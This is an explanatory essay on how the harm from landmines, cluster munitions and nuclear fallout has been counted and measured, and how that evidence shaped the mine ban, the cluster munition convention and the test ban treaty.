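The Monitor always gives its totals as "at least" a certain number and revises them as late records arrive. In 2008, for example, it learned of 256 more Afghan casualties from 2006. The first figures for 2025 changed much more. In June 2026, Norwegian People's Aid's *New Data Shows Thousands of Civilians Killed and Injured by Landmines* gave a preliminary total of "more than 5,000". This included 745 casualties in Myanmar, a figure that came only from UNICEF, the UN children's agency. By November the researchers had their other sources, and the figure for Myanmar was 1,891, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The June figure was almost two thirds lower than the 2,029 casualties recorded in Myanmar in 2024, but the November figure was only 7 per cent lower.

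The final total for 2025 was 10 per cent higher than that for 2024, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), and Human Rights Watch called it the highest since 2020. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), a Norwegian report, gives 1,955 dead and 4,930 injured. The total includes 44 more people whose survival the researchers presumably could not establish.

Annual changes like this are hard to interpret because the sources change as well as the danger. Libya's recorded casualties fell from more than 1,600 to 184 in 2017, and Landmine Monitor (2018) connected the drop to the loss of two key sources. Increases can also mislead. The Daily Signal's opinion piece *New York Times Gets the Facts Wrong on Land Mines* objected to press coverage of a jump in 2016 because almost all of the increase was in the "unknown" device category, which rose from 1,410 to 3,843, mostly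 in Yemen and Libya. The piece attributed most of these casualties to dud bombs. This is a fair objection to the word "landmine" in a headline, but it does not change the number of casualties.

The ICRC estimated 24,000 casualties a year in the mid-1990s, and the Monitor recorded just over 8,000 a year from 1999 to 2003. The difference can't be attributed to the treaty, because the ICRC's figure included unrecorded casualties and the Monitor's did not. The Monitor's own series is better evidence of a real decline, because recorded casualties fell below 5,500 a year by 2007 even though its sources were generally improving.

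### Two totals for Nigeria

Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* lists 296 casualties in Nigeria. In its annual report under the Mine Ban Treaty, the Nigerian government reported 577 for the same year and attributed all of them to antipersonnel mines. The government's number matches a UN database for the north-east of the country, where a third of the recorded incidents (109) were air strikes or artillery fire. The Monitor's definition excludes shells and bombs that explode on impact, because victims don't set them off.

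If 109 incidents are a third of the database, it holds about 330. If each incident had hurt the same number of people, removing that third would leave about 385 casualties, about 90 more than the Monitor's figure of 296. But an air strike usually hurts more people than a mine does. The definition explains the whole gap only if the 109 strikes caused 281 casualties, or 2.6 each, and the other 221 incidents caused 296, or 1.3 each. Those averages are plausible, but they do not prove that the two lists contain the same people. The Monitor took its figure from a separate conflict database, ACLED, and calls it a conservative minimum.

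A hospital planning for the wounded needs to know about all 577, while a team that teaches villagers to avoid mines needs the smaller number. But a government that labels victims of air strikes as mine casualties gives anyone who doubts the toll an easy reason to dismiss all of it.

### People who never reach a hospital

*Pattern of blast injuries* (Neubert, Gaeth and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 studies of injuries from mines and unexploded ordnance. Most of the studies relied on hospital records or registers. Some used the same register, so the reviewers could not simply add up their patients.

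Household surveys find casualties whom hospitals miss. In March 1994 Physicians for Human Rights sent a medical team to Mozambique, where about 3,400 people had lost limbs to mines since 1980 but nobody had directly estimated the deaths. The team went from house to house in Manica province and in Metuchira, a district in neighbouring Sofala. *Deaths and injuries caused by land mines in Mozambique* (Ascherio, Biellik and colleagues, 1995) reported 8.1 casualties per 1,000 living people in Manica and 16.7 in Metuchira, several times what hospital data had suggested. Of the victims, 48 per cent had died.

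Amputee counts alone can also be misleading. Manica had 3.2 amputees per 1,000 people and Metuchira had 2.3, but Metuchira had twice as many casualties relative to its population. An official with only a limb-fitting workshop's records would have sent help to Manica first. Surveys miss families that died together or fled, and two areas cannot represent a whole country.

Hospital records miss people who die before they arrive. The Iraqi city of Erbil had a single hospital for the war-wounded in its province. Shabila, Taha and Al-Hadithi (2010), in *Landmine injuries at the Emergency Management Center in Erbil, Iraq*, reviewed nine years of its records and found 285 mine patients, of whom six died. The typical journey to the hospital took five hours, and studies in Iran and Iraqi Kurdistan had found that 36 to 40 per cent of mine victims died before reaching care. If the lower share applied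 in Erbil, there would have been about 450 casualties, not counting people with minor wounds, who went to district hospitals.

### Rules for recorders

Until the 2010s, each group that recorded war deaths largely made up its own rules. In 2011, recorders from several countries met in London to discuss whether they could agree on common ones. Four years of consultation and drafting, with the ICRC and the International Criminal Court among the participants, led to Every Casualty Worldwide's *Standards for Casualty Recording* (2016), which covers violent deaths but not injuries. Its 58 standards deal with openness about the organisation, method, definitions, security and publication, according to Every Casualty Counts' *Ten years of the Standards for Casualty Recording*. Groups can adapt them to their own circumstances. One requirement is a codebook, a written set of procedures that all staff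 follow and outsiders can read. A group may change its method but has to announce the change, because readers may otherwise mistake its effect on the figures for a trend in deaths.

The UN human rights office, OHCHR, has recorded casualties in Afghanistan, Iraq, Ukraine, Yemen and elsewhere. Its *Guidance on Casualty Recording* (2019) describes how to assess each case. The recorder first considers how the source knows what happened and whether the source has a reason to exaggerate. An eyewitness is a primary source, and a newspaper or a relative who heard about it later is a secondary one. The recorder then checks whether the information makes sense and fits what they already know, such as whether there was fighting nearby that day.

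The recorder then looks for corroboration, normally from two more independent sources. A reliable eyewitness's account needs only one, which can be a wound that the recorder has seen and that fits the account. The sources' independence matters more than their number, so three newspapers that print the same Reuters report count as one source. OHCHR calls this problem circular reporting.

Witnesses take risks by talking, so OHCHR tells recorders to explain how they will use the information, get consent for that use, and keep the witness's identity and account confidential. Even with consent, a recorder may have to withhold a detail that could put someone in danger. Recorders keep witnesses' contact details so that they can ask for consent again if the use changes. They should also revise entries as new facts emerge and publish their definitions along with their totals.

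High standards of evidence exclude deaths reported by only one source, which are most common where the fighting is worst. OHCHR eventually stopped producing casualty figures for Syria because it couldn't get reliable information. Users can easily mistake missing data for a fall in deaths.

The benefits of recording casualties are usually local. By OHCHR's own account, UN casualty records in Afghanistan led to the clearance of unexploded ordnance in particular places and to changes in "no-strike lists" of sites that forces must not attack. In Ukraine, evidence of harm from stationing soldiers among civilians led commanders to move some of the soldiers. These changes did not require a new treaty or a finding that anyone had broken the law, since a recorded casualty is not in itself a violation.

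### Counting from the news

Action on Armed Violence (AOAV), a British charity, takes a cheaper approach by counting the casualties of explosive weapons from English-language news. It adapted its method from a model by Nathan Taback and Robin Coupland, the surgeon who had described mine injuries for the ICRC. Staff search Google News for words such as "air strike" and "mortar". They record an incident if it has a clear date, a place more precise than a country, and a definite number of casualties.

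AOAV's *Methodology* describes several weaknesses in its casualty counts. Countries where few reporters write in English look safer than they are. Staff do not record reports of deaths that can't be tied to a single event, such as 150 people killed by shelling over a week, so the heaviest bombardments are among the most likely to go uncounted. They rarely learn whether an injured person later died. They also treat casualties as civilians unless a report states or implies otherwise, which raises the civilian share when reporters don't mention that a victim was a fighter.

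That last rule matters because the civilian share was AOAV's main contribution to the 2022 political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas. Year after year, its data showed that civilians made up about nine in ten of the people killed or injured by explosive weapons in such areas, and campaigners repeated the figure throughout the talks. Even if a third of those recorded as civilians had really been fighters, civilians would still have made up 60 per cent of the casualties.

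The figure's influence on governments is harder to judge. The figure made it difficult to present civilian deaths in bombed towns as rare accidents, but the states committed only to restrict or refrain from using such weapons, as appropriate, where they expect harm to civilians. The declaration also asks states to collect and share data on the harm where feasible, and it recognises the need to help victims.

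### Estimating the cases nobody listed

Recorders know their lists are incomplete, and capture–recapture is one way to estimate how many casualties they miss. The name comes from ecology, where a biologist catches some fish, marks them, puts them back, and later counts how many of the next catch are marked. With casualties, two separate lists replace the two catches.

Suppose that a hospital has a list of 400 mine victims in a province and a charity has a list of 300, and that 120 people appear on both. The hospital recorded 120 of the charity's 300 people, or 40 per cent. If it also recorded 40 per cent of everyone else, its 400 patients are 40 per cent of all victims, which makes 1,000. The general formula multiplies the two lists and divides by the overlap:

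400 × 300 / 120 = 1,000

Together the lists contain 580 different people (400 + 300 − 120), so an estimated 420 victims appear on neither.

The reasoning assumes that the lists are independent. Suppose instead that the charity got many of its names from the hospital, so that 200 people appear on both lists. The formula then gives 400 × 300 / 200 = 600 victims. Since the lists contain 500 different people, they seem to have missed only 100, although the true number of victims could still be 1,000.

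Other mistakes push the estimate up. If the hospital mostly treats soldiers and the charity mostly visits farmers, the overlap might be only 40, and the formula would give 3,000. If a clerk misses 20 of the original 120 matches because the two lists spell the names differently, the overlap falls to 100 and the estimate rises to 1,200. Statisticians prefer three or more lists, which let them test whether some lists tend to include the same people. Adding lists still won't reveal people who had no chance of appearing on any of them, such as a family killed in a place that no recorder can reach.

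The method works on any kind of event, including AI incidents, provided that someone can match individual entries. Similar totals are not enough. In 2024 the Monitor recorded 293 mine casualties in Ukraine and OHCHR recorded 283. For Yemen, the Monitor recorded 265 and another project recorded 260. The Monitor's researchers took the close match as a sign that all the recorders faced the same shortage of data and were missing many of the same people.

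### The dispute over Iraq

In the public dispute over deaths in Iraq after the 2003 invasion, a list of recorded deaths gave a much lower total than a survey estimate. Iraq Body Count, a volunteer project, lists civilian deaths from violence, mainly from news reports. In October 2006 its total was under 50,000. That month *The Lancet* published a survey by American and Iraqi researchers, who had interviewed 1,849 households in 47 places. They estimated that about 655,000 more people had died than would have died at the pre-war death rate, about 601,000 of them violently. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the total ran from about 393,000 to 943,000.

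The survey also included fighters and deaths from other causes, but that could hardly explain why its estimate of violent deaths was twelve times as high. Iraq Body Count objected that the survey implied about a thousand violent deaths a day in the first half of 2006, of which fewer than one in ten came to public notice. Defenders of the survey replied that news reports miss most deaths in a war, and that most families asked for a death certificate had produced one. The estimate of violent deaths was based on about 300 deaths in the sample, so each represented about 2,000. A few unusually dangerous streets could therefore have raised it greatly, and critics argued that the way interviewers chose houses favoured such streets.

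Later estimates fell in between, though the number is still not settled. In January 2008 the Iraq Family Health Survey, run by the Iraqi government with the World Health Organization, published results from 9,345 households. It estimated 151,000 violent deaths up to June 2006 (range 104,000 to 223,000), a quarter of the *Lancet* figure and about three times Iraq Body Count's. In 2009 an American association of pollsters censured the leader of the *Lancet* survey for refusing to disclose details of his methods. His university found that interviewers had recorded names against the agreed rules, and suspended his right to lead research on human subjects. A further survey, published in 2013 and covering the years to 2011, estimated about 405,000 excess deaths, with a range of 48,000 to 751,000.

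In December 2005 President George W. Bush, asked how many Iraqis had died, said about 30,000, close to Iraq Body Count's total at the time. Ten months later he dismissed the *Lancet* estimate as not credible. The British government also rejected it, although the Ministry of Defence's chief scientific adviser had privately called the study's design robust. Leaders could accept a list of reported deaths because it was hard to deny, and it suited them to treat this minimum as the total. The *Lancet* estimate was meant to include unreported deaths, but leaders could attack its method, and for months people argued about sampling instead of the war.

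In 2016, John Chilcot's official inquiry into Britain's part in the Iraq War called on governments to document what their military action does to civilians, as Hamourtziadou notes in *Human Security and the Emergence of Modern-Day Body Counts*. The inquiry also found that ministers had looked into civilian deaths largely to rebut accusations against coalition forces.

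## Cluster munitions: field failure rates against manufacturers' claims

Campaigners against cluster munitions had casualty counts as incomplete as those from Iraq, but their most important dispute with governments was over how many bomblets fail to explode on landing. Deminers in the olive groves of southern Lebanon found a failure rate about ten times higher than armies had measured on test ranges.

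### How the weapon works

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets. One shell can therefore hit troops or vehicles spread over a wider area than an ordinary shell can. The M85, made by Israel Military Industries, is a typical artillery bomblet, about as wide as a golf ball. Each shell carries 49 of them. A timer opens the shell about 500 metres above the ground, a powder charge pushes the bomblets out of the back, and the shell's spin throws them apart. A ribbon unfurls from each bomblet, slows it and unscrews the striker, a pin that holds a small slide in place. The bomblet's spin then moves the slide outwards, which brings the detonator under the striker and arms the bomblet. When the bomblet lands, the striker hits the detonator.

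A bomblet that fails at any of these steps becomes a dud. Duds are small and often lie in plain sight, so children pick them up, and farmers hit them with hoes. Some hang from branches by their ribbons. When someone sets off a dud, fragments fly in all directions and are likely to kill or maim people nearby too, according to the ICRC. Above all, duds are numerous. The UN-backed clearance centre in southern Lebanon estimated that Israel fired about four million bomblets of all types there in the summer of 2006, and that a million failed to explode.

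### Counting the casualties

Handicap International, an aid organisation that works with disabled people, published the first global count of cluster munition victims in *Fatal Footprint* (2006). It confirmed 11,044 casualties in 24 countries and areas, 27 per cent of them children. Six months later, its *Circle of Impact* (2007) raised the total to 13,306 in 25 countries and areas. For the second report, the organisation collected more than 100,000 records of people hurt by mines and other explosives from at least 45 sources, including national databases, charities and news reports, but counted only the cluster munition casualties it could cross-check. This left out many victims, because most records do not identify the device. In Cambodia, which had more than 65,000 casualty files, it could count only 127 people.

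Both reports put the civilian share of casualties at 98 per cent. The 2007 figure counts everyone not listed as a soldier as a civilian, including 3,906 people whose status the records do not give. Even if all 3,906 had been soldiers, civilians would still make up 69 per cent. More seriously, many databases leave out soldiers and insurgents, and few record casualties during the attacks themselves. The 98 per cent figure is therefore good evidence about the victims of duds, who are mostly people farming, herding or playing, but much weaker evidence about the victims of the attacks.

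Handicap International estimated that the true number of casualties was between 55,000 and 100,000. Its country figures fit the lower end better. The low estimates add up to about 56,000. The report's high total of 64,982 includes only the four countries that had a separate high figure, and adding the single estimates for the other countries raises it to about 78,000. Vietnam alone accounts for roughly two thirds of the total, although the researchers had confirmed only 2,080 casualties there. *Cluster Munition Monitor 2010* later gave a range of 58,000 to 85,000, with 16,816 confirmed, and warned that the estimates for some countries might be inflated.

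These counts left little doubt that duds kept hurting civilians long after wars ended. But most of the casualties came from old designs, and governments that wanted to keep the weapon said newer bomblets had solved the problem.

### The bomblet that was supposed to solve the problem

The BLU-26, the most widely used bomblet of the war in Southeast Asia, failed 26 per cent of the time even in ideal test conditions, the Mail & Guardian reported. Israel Military Industries designed the M85 to do far better by adding a self-destruct device. The device lights a slow-burning charge, which sets off the detonator about 15 seconds later if the landing has not already done so. Some governments proposed a treaty that would ban only bomblets without such a device, or only those that failed more than 1 per cent of the time. If the M85 performed as claimed, it would have stayed legal under either rule.

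The manufacturer told an Australian Senate committee in February 2007 that the M85 submunition had a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 per cent. British commanders who used it in Iraq in 2003 assumed that 0.74 per cent would fail. A Norwegian bomb disposal expert who worked there afterwards remembered two to four duds per shell, or 4 to 8 per cent, but nobody had kept systematic records.

Even on the test range, bomblets failed more often than manufacturers claimed. In 2005 the British army tested its M85 bomblets in Norway, and 2.3 per cent failed. Norway owned the same bomblet under a German name and had promised to accept a failure rate of no more than 1 per cent from any bomblet, in any climate or terrain. When the press reported that Norway's own stock had failed 2.04 per cent of the time, the defence minister ordered a larger trial. In autumn 2006, gunners fired 192 shells at a field of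 sand and gravel, where sensors recorded each explosion. Of the 9,408 bomblets, 104 (1.11 per cent) failed.

In *M85* (2007), King, Dullum and Østern then investigated how the bomblet had performed in Lebanon. King was a former British bomb disposal officer, Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, and Østern advised Norwegian People's Aid, which wanted a ban. Norway's foreign ministry paid for the work.

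Israel had not published its firing records, so the team had to estimate from debris how many bomblets had been fired. Each shell leaves an empty casing, a base and a metal plate, and the casing usually digs a crater. The team mapped these to work out how many shells had opened over a site, then multiplied by 49, the number of bomblets in each shell. Deminers searched the surface and then the soil to a depth of 20 centimetres, and they photographed and logged each dud. Near the village of Aytarun they found traces of at most four shells, or 196 bomblets, and confirmed 19 duds, for a published failure rate of 9.6 per cent. One of the four shells probably belonged to a neighbouring strike, which would raise the rate to nearly 13 per cent.

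| Place | Bomblets | Duds | Published failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian range, lower firing charge | 6,272 | 58 | 0.92% |
| Norwegian range, higher firing charge | 3,136 | 46 | 1.47% |
| Lebanon, site CBU 804 | at most 196 | 19 | at least 9.6% |
| Lebanon, site CBU 805 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Lebanon, site CBU 601 Alpha | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The three Lebanese sites had a total of 42 duds among 392 bomblets, or 10.7 per cent. The team counted only bomblets from shells that had opened normally. Three other shells at the last site had opened too low or crashed, leaving 43 duds. Including them would have raised the rate at that site to 25 per cent.

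### The objections

The debris largely made up for the lack of Israel's firing records, without which some argued that nobody could calculate a failure rate. But the sample was small and biased. The team could study only places where someone had already reported duds, so it would have missed any strike that left none, as King and colleagues acknowledged. This bias cannot explain the result, though. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, four shells would leave about two duds, and the deminers confirmed 19. At another site, where the team could not count the shells, 20 duds lay in a square 50 metres across. At 1 per cent, about 40 shells aimed at the same spot would be needed to leave that many. The average failure rate for all the M85s fired in Lebanon may have been lower than 10 per cent, but it can hardly have been close to 1 per cent.

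Switzerland said it had modified its version of the M85. King and colleagues replied that the changes would not affect most causes of failure. The self-destruct device works only if the bomblet has armed. If another bomblet dents it on the way out of the shell and its slide jams, it cannot arm and will be a dud. The device also shares a detonator with the impact mechanism, so a bad detonator disables both.

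The Norwegian trial could reveal little about these problems. On hard gravel almost every armed bomblet exploded on landing, so only 35 self-destruct devices had to work, and nine of them failed. Without the devices, the failure rate would have been 1.38 per cent instead of 1.11. In mud or thick grass, many more bomblets would have depended on them. The bomblets in Lebanon were also six or seven years older than Norway's. Yet conditions in Lebanon were fairly easy, with mostly hard ground and gun crews who were not under fire.

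Norway's trial was careful, and the government published the result. The 1.11 per cent failure rate was probably accurate for that ammunition on that gravel, but it was a mistake to treat that rate as a forecast for wars in other places.

Establishing a very low failure rate also takes a very large test. If *n* bomblets all explode, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below *p* only when (1 − *p*)ⁿ is 0.05 or less. For a limit of 1 per cent, that takes 299 bomblets with no duds. For 0.06 per cent it takes 4,992 with no duds, or 7,905 with one. The result holds only for conditions like those of the test, and the same is true when AI models are tested before release.

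The manufacturer's 0.06 per cent was low partly because it counted only armed duds. Germany proposed a similar measure in the CCW in 2007, with a limit of 1 per cent. King and colleagues gave the example of 5,000 bomblets that leave 350 duds, of which 35 are armed. The failure rate is 7 per cent, but the "hazardous" rate is 0.7 per cent, so the weapon would meet Germany's limit.

Counting this way makes sense only if unarmed duds are safe. Norway's defence researchers tested this by putting unarmed duds in cement mixers for up to half an hour, to imitate rough handling and transport. They expected to confirm that the duds were safe, but 18 of the 93 M85s exploded. In Lebanon, about half the M85 duds were armed, so even the hazardous rate there was around 5 per cent.

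### The Oslo process and the burden of proof

By the time the M85 study appeared in December 2007, governments were already negotiating a treaty. The war in Lebanon had given the issue momentum before the CCW's review conference in November 2006. Handicap International counted six states in favour of a ban at the start of the conference and 25 at the end, but the parties could not agree to negotiate one. Norway then invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007, following the model of the Ottawa talks on mines. Of the 50 that attended, 47 committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008 that would ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians".

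That phrase left open which cluster munitions the treaty would ban. Negotiators could have listed the unacceptable types, which would have required supporters of a ban to make the case against each one. Instead, the drafts defined the weapon broadly and left room for exceptions that governments would have to justify. This shifted the burden of proof to the states that opposed a full ban, as in the campaign against mines, according to *Cluster Munitions*, a chapter of an online course by the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. Dunworth (2020), in *Humanitarian Disarmament Consolidated?*, argues that the treaty's definition has essentially the same effect. *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the treaty from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), names a chapter after the change.

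The M85 was the obvious candidate for an exception, and the Lebanese figures came out five months before the final negotiations in Dublin. Under the old arrangement, a government could have pointed to a failure rate of about 1 per cent in tests, and campaigners would have had to prove that the weapon did worse in every war. In the Oslo talks, the government had to defend the test result against the only systematic field data, which contradicted it. Supporters of a treaty also addressed the military argument. *Cluster weapons* (Dullum, 2008), written for Norway's foreign ministry, examined the weapon's military usefulness and possible substitutes.

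The M85 study helped to defeat Britain's proposal to exempt bomblets with a fail-safe mechanism. It was not the reason the Oslo process began, and Norway and Austria had suspended use of their own M85s before it came out. On 28 May 2008, in the last week of the Dublin conference, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would give up all its cluster munitions, including the M85. He was also under pressure from the press and from retired commanders who had called for a ban, so the field data were probably only part of the reason. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions* records that dozens of governments went from defending the weapon to banning it between 2006 and 2008.

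### What the convention leaves out

The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans any conventional munition designed to scatter explosive bomblets that weigh less than 20 kilograms each. It does not set a maximum failure rate, which would have required international inspectors to agree on how to test. It leaves out munitions that release only smoke, flares or electronic effects, munitions meant solely for air defence, and mines, which have their own treaty.

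The most disputed exception covers weapons that carry fewer than ten bomblets, each of which weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and has electronic devices to destroy and to deactivate itself. The M85 meets none of these conditions. Some artillery shells with two target-seeking bomblets, such as the French and Swedish BONUS, meet them all. Negotiators accepted these weapons because so few bomblets, each aimed at a vehicle, would not strike a wide area or leave many duds. But this reasoning relies on the weapons' design, and King and colleagues pointed out that they are too expensive to fire in the numbers needed to prove their reliability. If one of them fails often, the harm is limited mainly by the small number of bomblets.

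The conference adopted the text on 30 May 2008. In December, 94 states signed it and four ratified it on the same day, according to *Cluster Munitions and International Humanitarian Law* (2009). The largest owners of cluster munitions, including the United States, Russia and China, did not join and continued to negotiate in the CCW. The Acronym Institute doubted that the CCW would have taken up the subject without the Oslo process. The CCW's draft protocol would have banned only bomblets made before 1980, and the talks collapsed in 2011 because supporters of the convention did not want a weaker rule alongside it.

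The Heritage Foundation's *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions* argued that the weapon was still useful and that responsible use was lawful. In 2008 the Pentagon decided that after 2018 it would stop using bomblets that failed more than 1 per cent of the time, but it dropped the deadline in 2017 because it did not have enough replacements. When it sent cluster shells to Ukraine in 2023, it said their failure rate was no higher than 2.35 per cent, again on the basis of tests.

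### Lithuania and the state of the treaty

Russia has used cluster munitions heavily in Ukraine since 2022, and Ukraine has used them too. Neither has joined the convention. Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 that it was leaving, citing "significant advancements" in the technology, including better self-destruct mechanisms. It became the first state to leave when its withdrawal took effect in March 2025.

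Norwegian People's Aid reissued the M85 study in response, according to its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025). The notice maintains that no new bomblet on the market or in development changes the study's conclusions. It adds that a lower failure rate would not be enough, because cluster munitions release so many bomblets. At a 10 per cent failure rate, 500 missiles with one warhead each leave 50 duds, while 500 missiles with 950 bomblets each leave 47,500. Even at 1 per cent, the cluster munitions used in Lebanon would have left about 40,000 duds.

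This is a strong answer to the claim about technology, since Lithuania has not produced field results to compare with those from Lebanon. As with mines, it does not settle how much a government that fears invasion should value the weapon. But the duds would probably land on Lithuania's own farmland, and the government would need to know the field failure rate to plan the clearance.

About 110 states remain in the convention. They held a review conference in Laos in the autumn of 2026, one of the meetings that Fruet (2026) covers in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*. Laos had 4,837 confirmed casualties in the 2007 count, more than any other country, from bomblets that American aircraft had dropped more than thirty years before that count.

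## Nuclear fallout: measuring exposure in children's teeth

Opponents of nuclear testing in the 1950s had no casualty list like the one for Laos. They expected fallout, the radioactive debris that drifts down after a nuclear explosion, to cause cancers. But those cancers would appear years later, among many more with other causes, and no doctor could trace a patient's leukaemia to a particular test. Scientists and volunteers in St Louis, Missouri, measured exposure instead, by finding out how much of one radioactive substance had entered children's bodies.

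### From a bomb test to a baby tooth

The substance was strontium-90, a radioactive form of the metal strontium that nuclear explosions produce. Half of any quantity decays in about 28 years. Large explosions pushed it into the stratosphere, and rain and snow brought it down over the following years. It behaves chemically like calcium, so grass takes it up from the soil, cows eat the grass, and it passes into their milk. Milk supplied about half the strontium-90 in the human diet, according to *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet by the Committee for Nuclear Information, which ran the St Louis project. Children's bodies build strontium-90 into bone, where it irradiates the marrow.

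Bone is hard to sample in living people, and it slowly renews itself. The crown of a tooth does not renew itself, so the strontium in it stays there once it has formed, as Rosenthal, the chemist who ran the St Louis laboratory, explained in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*. About a third of a baby incisor's crown forms before birth and the rest in infancy, and the child sheds the tooth at around seven. The strontium in an incisor shed in 1958 therefore came from what the mother and baby had eaten in about 1951.

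Rosenthal found that the strontium in teeth, per gram of calcium, was a fixed fraction of the strontium in local milk. For a bottle-fed child's incisor, his estimates give:

0.32 × 1.6 × 0.18 + 0.68 × 1.0 × 0.8 ≈ 0.64

The first term covers the 32 per cent of the crown that forms before birth. The mother's whole diet has 1.6 times as much strontium per gram of calcium as milk, and 18 per cent of that ratio carries over to the baby. The second term covers the 68 per cent that forms while the baby lives on milk, and assumes that 80 per cent of milk's ratio carries over. The two terms add up to 0.64, close to the 0.63 that Rosenthal reported. The match proves little because he had picked the 80 per cent as a compromise between other estimates, but strontium in teeth did rise linearly with strontium in milk for children born from 1951 to 1963.

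### A fishing boat, a petition and the milk supply

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its yield was about 15 megatons, though its designers had expected about 8, according to the Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*. Fallout covered a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and the crew developed radiation sickness. Steven Simon, André Bouville and Charles Land of the US National Cancer Institute estimated in American Scientist (2006) that the 23 men received between 1.7 and 6 grays in the 14 days they took to reach harbour. A gray is a unit of absorbed radiation, and natural sources outside the body give a person about a thousandth of a gray a year. Fallout also reached more than 80 people on two nearby atolls.

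Here, unusually, everyone could see which test had made people ill. The case got wide publicity, and public fear of fallout grew as the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958 (the National Security Archive's count). But the crew had been fairly close to a huge explosion that went wrong, so their illness could not show whether routine tests endangered people thousands of kilometres away.

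In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling spoke about that danger at Washington University in St Louis. He and two professors there, the physicist Edward Condon and the biologist Barry Commoner, drafted a petition against nuclear testing. By January 1958, when Pauling presented it to the United Nations, 9,235 scientists had signed it, according to *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (The Appendix, 2014). The petition showed that many scientists were worried, but it did not measure how much strontium people had absorbed.

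The US government knew more about fallout than it had told the public. Its Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, had begun a secret study of fallout, Project Sunshine, in the early 1950s. *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021) reports that the project collected more than 1,500 human samples, many of them from dead children in Europe and Australia whose parents had not consented. The US Public Health Service worked more openly. In 1957 it began testing milk from five cities, and St Louis had the highest level of strontium-90. The service reassured residents that drinking such milk for life would give them only a quarter of the safe exposure. This assumed that radiation does no harm below some threshold, an idea many physicists rejected. Radiation protection today generally assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level.

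By 1961 the government was also publishing measurements of air, water, diet, soil and animal bone, as in the *Fallout Program Quarterly Summary Report* (1961) from the commission's Health and Safety Laboratory (HASL). The St Louis group added public data on people, but it did not discover that fallout had reached the food supply.

### The Baby Tooth Survey

In the journal *Nature* in August 1958, the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed an international census of baby teeth. The Committee for Nuclear Information, which scientists and civic leaders had founded in St Louis that spring, took up the idea in December. Women were 93 of the committee's 185 founding members, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia, and women volunteers did much of the collecting. Louise Reiss, a physician, directed the survey. She had little time, because children were already shedding the teeth that had formed before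 the big hydrogen bomb tests, and families were throwing them away.

Schools, libraries and later drugstores handed out forms that asked for details such as the child's date of birth. Each child who sent in a tooth got a button that read "I Gave My Tooth to Science". In one month of 1960 the survey received 10,000 teeth. Volunteers numbered them, and dentists noted the condition of each one. The survey then grouped the teeth by type, birth date, place and whether the child had been bottle-fed. A laboratory crushed each group into powder and measured its strontium-90 and calcium. A commercial laboratory in New Jersey did this until Washington University opened its own in 1961 with a $197,454 federal grant.

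The laboratory had to measure teeth in groups because it could not measure a single tooth accurately. Researchers could therefore track children's average exposure, but they could not give parents results for their own children or check later whether the children with the most strontium fell ill.

*Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* (Reiss, 1961) reported the first results, from 20,439 teeth, in *Science* that November. Reiss found that teeth and bone take up strontium-90 and calcium in the same ratio, so teeth could be measured in place of bone. The incisors of bottle-fed children born in late 1954 contained roughly three times as much strontium-90 as those of bottle-fed children born in late 1951. The first two rows below are from her paper, and the others are from Rosenthal's later work. A picocurie is a unit of radioactivity equal to about two atoms decaying per minute.

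| Birth date of St Louis children | Strontium-90 in incisors (picocuries per gram of calcium) |
|---|---|
| Late 1951 | 0.19 |
| Late 1954 | 0.59 |
| 1956 | 2.19 |
| 1957 | 2.79 |
| 1958 | 3.46 |
| Late 1963 to early 1964 | 10.6 |

The donors were volunteers, not a random sample, but the pattern also appeared elsewhere. Compared with St Louis children born in the same years, children born in California had about half as much strontium in their teeth, and children in east Texas and New Orleans had about a quarter more. German teeth from 1952 to 1954 matched those from St Louis.

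When governments made the treaty, nobody could have known of the fiftyfold rise that popular accounts often mention, because children born in 1963 did not lose their incisors until about 1970. The tooth results that Rosenthal published in 1963 covered only children born up to 1957, and he put the rise since 1951 at sevenfold (the table implies more, probably because it combines two sets of measurements). The committee did announce a thirtyfold increase in 1963, but that figure probably drew on other samples, such as fetal bone.

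### How much the teeth influenced the treaty

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958. The talks kept stalling because Washington wanted inspections and Moscow resisted them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. They collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, and resumed in 1961. President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had proposed a limited ban in 1959, and Macmillan and President Kennedy proposed an atmospheric ban in September 1961, two months before Reiss's paper came out. So the idea of banning only tests that spread fallout cannot have come from the tooth results.

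They do not explain the breakthrough either. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the two superpowers close to nuclear war, and afterwards both leaders saw the need for a treaty. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy promised to halt atmospheric tests as long as other countries did. According to the Arms Control Association, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted a limited ban on 2 July because it would avoid the dispute about inspections. Negotiators in Moscow agreed on the text on 25 July, after 12 days of talks.

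The survey was more likely to have influenced the American side. Kennedy's science adviser received its results and discussed them with him. Alvarez and Mangano also retell a story from Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen that the president, on learning that rain brought fallout to the ground, looked out at the rain and said nothing for several minutes. The Appendix credits the survey with persuading Kennedy to sign the treaty, but there is little evidence for this. It mentions a telephone call from Kennedy to Reiss, which her son remembered.

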